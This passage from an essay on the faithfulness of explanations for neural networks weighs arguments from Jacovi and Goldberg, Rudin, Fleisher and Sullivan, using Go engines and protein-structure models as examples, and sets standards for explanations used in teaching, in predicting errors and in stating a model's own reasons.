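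Even perfect prediction wouldn't show how the engine reaches its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case that shows why this assumption is unsafe. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a formula that uses race can match the scores of a program that doesn't. Likewise, an explanation that predicts an engine well might name something that is only correlated with what the engine responds to. To rule this out, the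 analyst has to intervene inside the network.

### The compression argument

The engineer's objection is that no readable explanation could be faithful, because a network is far too large to fit into a paragraph. The numbers are certainly lopsided. A hundred words chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most

100 · log₂ 50,000 ≈ 1,560 bits.

A network with 30 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 480 million bits, far more than a paragraph. Even though many settings of the parameters produce nearly the same behaviour, each paragraph must therefore describe a vast number of different networks, and it can't be exactly right about all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg accept an argument of this kind and conclude that any explanation will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", arguing that if one matched the model completely,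 we could throw away the model and use the explanation instead.

This is a good argument against a paragraph that claims to describe the whole network, but a much weaker one against an explanation of a single decision. "The engine rates R14 above K10, but would rate K10 above R14 if it treated the upper-right group as having another liberty" is a claim about one position and one change. It leaves out a great deal but can still be true, just as it can be true that a number with a million digits is even.

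A short explanation of one decision becomes less accurate when a reader applies it to other positions, which is usually why she wanted it. Some decisions may not have a short explanation even on their own. If a preference results from thousands of small influences, as may be the case with move 37, naming any one of them explains very little. Researchers have to find out case by case how briefly a decision can be explained, because they can't infer it from the size of the network.

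### Useful falsehoods

Some philosophers go further and argue that an explanation can be false in places and still give real understanding. Fleisher defends this view against what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that post-hoc explanations probably don't provide much understanding because they compute something different from the original model and match it imperfectly. He accepts both points but denies that the conclusion follows, because the same is true of respected scientific models.

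His examples are idealisations, which are deliberate misrepresentations that serve a purpose. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact. Biologists have used a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. The false assumptions keep the models simple. They can also indicate what makes no important difference, as with the interactions between molecules, or set aside real influences so that one causal pattern stands out, as with the bats.

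Fleisher thinks explanations of networks can work the same way. One method, LIME, approximates a complicated model with a simple linear formula that is roughly right for inputs similar to the one being explained. In one demonstration, it showed that a classifier of wolves and huskies was relying on the snow in the background. People who saw LIME's output could learn something true and important about the classifier, even though the classifier didn't compute LIME's formula.

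Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but wants evidence that the falsehoods are harmless. She compares the gas law, which ignores something that hardly matters under ordinary conditions, with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and so distorted what people wanted to know.

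One of Sullivan's tests for telling the two apart is

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ I.

X is everything the model takes into account, b is its decision, and I contains the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any feature in I should leave b unchanged. If an explanation of R14 mentions only the upper-right group, altering the other groups shouldn't make the engine prefer K10. An explanation that mentions every group passes automatically, so an explanation should also mention as few groups as possible. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies this test, but some come close. Jacovi and Goldberg describe earlier work that erased the supposedly least relevant words of a text to see whether the decision stayed the same, and Tan and Zhang searched for residues they could remove without changing AlphaFold2's predicted fold.

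Sullivan also objects that Fleisher shows only that methods such as LIME aim at good idealisation, not that they achieve it. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the original model in only about 85% of cases. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about which features mattered, and claims only that they could succeed in principle.

Rudin objects that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and if we can't tell which cases are which, we can't rely on any of them. Physicists can rely on the gas law because they know it works at low pressure and high temperature and fails at high pressure. Before anyone had discovered the liberty rule's weakness with rings, a user would have trusted it there as much as anywhere else, and calling it an idealisation wouldn't have helped her. We can defend an explanation of a network as an idealisation only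 once someone has tested where it fails, which usually takes a deliberate search.

Rudin also concludes that if we can't trust the explanation, we can't trust the model. This doesn't hold for Go or proteins, because players trust KataGo for winning and biologists trust a predicted structure after an experiment confirms it. Her argument is about decisions such as bail, where she recommends simple models that people can read directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports her proposed rule that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without proving that no readable model is about as accurate. Many of her examples use a few meaningful facts, such as age and number of past crimes. Nobody has a readable program that plays Go like KataGo, so for now we can only choose between imperfect explanations and none.

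### Explanations for teaching

How faithful an explanation must be depends on its use. A student who wants to play better doesn't need to know what went on inside the engine. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, define understanding through human abilities, which suits teaching. The explanation should be true of the game or the protein and help the learner with new cases. It can still be false in the way Sullivan considers harmless. For example, a coach can teach "corners first, then sides" and ignore the exceptions if they rarely decide a beginner's games.

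The chess plans that o3 wrote from an engine's analysis partly meet this standard, since they helped students in Cui and colleagues' study play out the puzzles. But each plan covered one position, so the study doesn't show that the students learned anything they could use in the next position. RumiFold's explanations of protein function don't meet the standard. Only about half got both the functional residues and the function right, and a biologist who needed the explanation couldn't tell which ones were right. RumiFold also doesn't rely on its own text, but this separate fault wouldn't matter for teaching.

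### Explanations for predicting errors

Someone who wants to know when to distrust a model needs an explanation that is right about the cases where the model is wrong. These cases are often rare, so she should test the explanation on unusual inputs and report those results separately, as in the example with rings. The explanation needn't describe how the model reaches its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with its decisions. Rudin suggests calling explanations of this kind summaries of a model's predictions instead, which would prevent some confusion.

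"KataGo often treats closed rings as safe when they are about to be captured" is a good summary in this sense. A player can use it to decide when to be suspicious of KataGo's judgment without knowing how the network evaluates a ring. It doesn't protect against weaknesses that nobody has found yet. A comparable summary for AlphaFold 3 is that it often keeps its predicted fold when unsuitable residues replace many of the original ones. A biologist planning to disrupt a protein should take this seriously, but Feldman and colleagues replaced at least 5% of the residues, so their results don't show how often AlphaFold 3 would be wrong about a single mutation.

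### The model's own reason

The strictest standard applies to the claim that an explanation gives the model's own reason. The model has to represent the named feature when it produces the answer in question, and the feature has to count in favour of that answer if the model represents it accurately. Erasing the representation also has to weaken the answer more than an equally large random change does. The random change shows how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network.

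This standard allows an explanation to be incomplete. Davidson remarks that what we later call *the* reason was often, when the person acted, one consideration among many. The same can be true of an engine. If it gives R14 a probability of 60% and K10 a probability of 12%, its preference for R14 on a log scale is log(60/12) ≈ 1.6. Suppose that erasing the group's shortage of liberties lowers this to 1.1, while random changes of the same size barely affect it. The shortage is then *a* reason for R14. To call it *the* reason, we would want the preference to reverse when the shortage is erased, but not when other features are. Sometimes two features are each enough to support the move, so erasing either one alone changes nothing. The experimenter then has to erase both together before concluding that neither mattered.

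An explanation can therefore leave out most of what a network computed and still give one of the network's reasons. A feature that made no difference to the output isn't one of those reasons, even if the explanation's statement about it is true and instructive.

By this standard, nobody has shown that LoGos's explanations give its reasons. Amateurs judged only whether the explanations were true of the board, and nobody has changed the stated reasons or erased the matching representations to see whether the moves change. Since LoGos generates its own explanations, one successful test wouldn't be enough to trust the next explanation. Its stated reasons would also have to change when the causes of its moves change.

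The evidence is better for ESMFold, although it can't write anything. Opposite charges favour hairpins in real proteins, and Lu and colleagues' steering suggests that ESMFold's internal representation of charge can push it towards predicting one. The evidence still lacks the erasure test on a hairpin that ESMFold predicts without interference.
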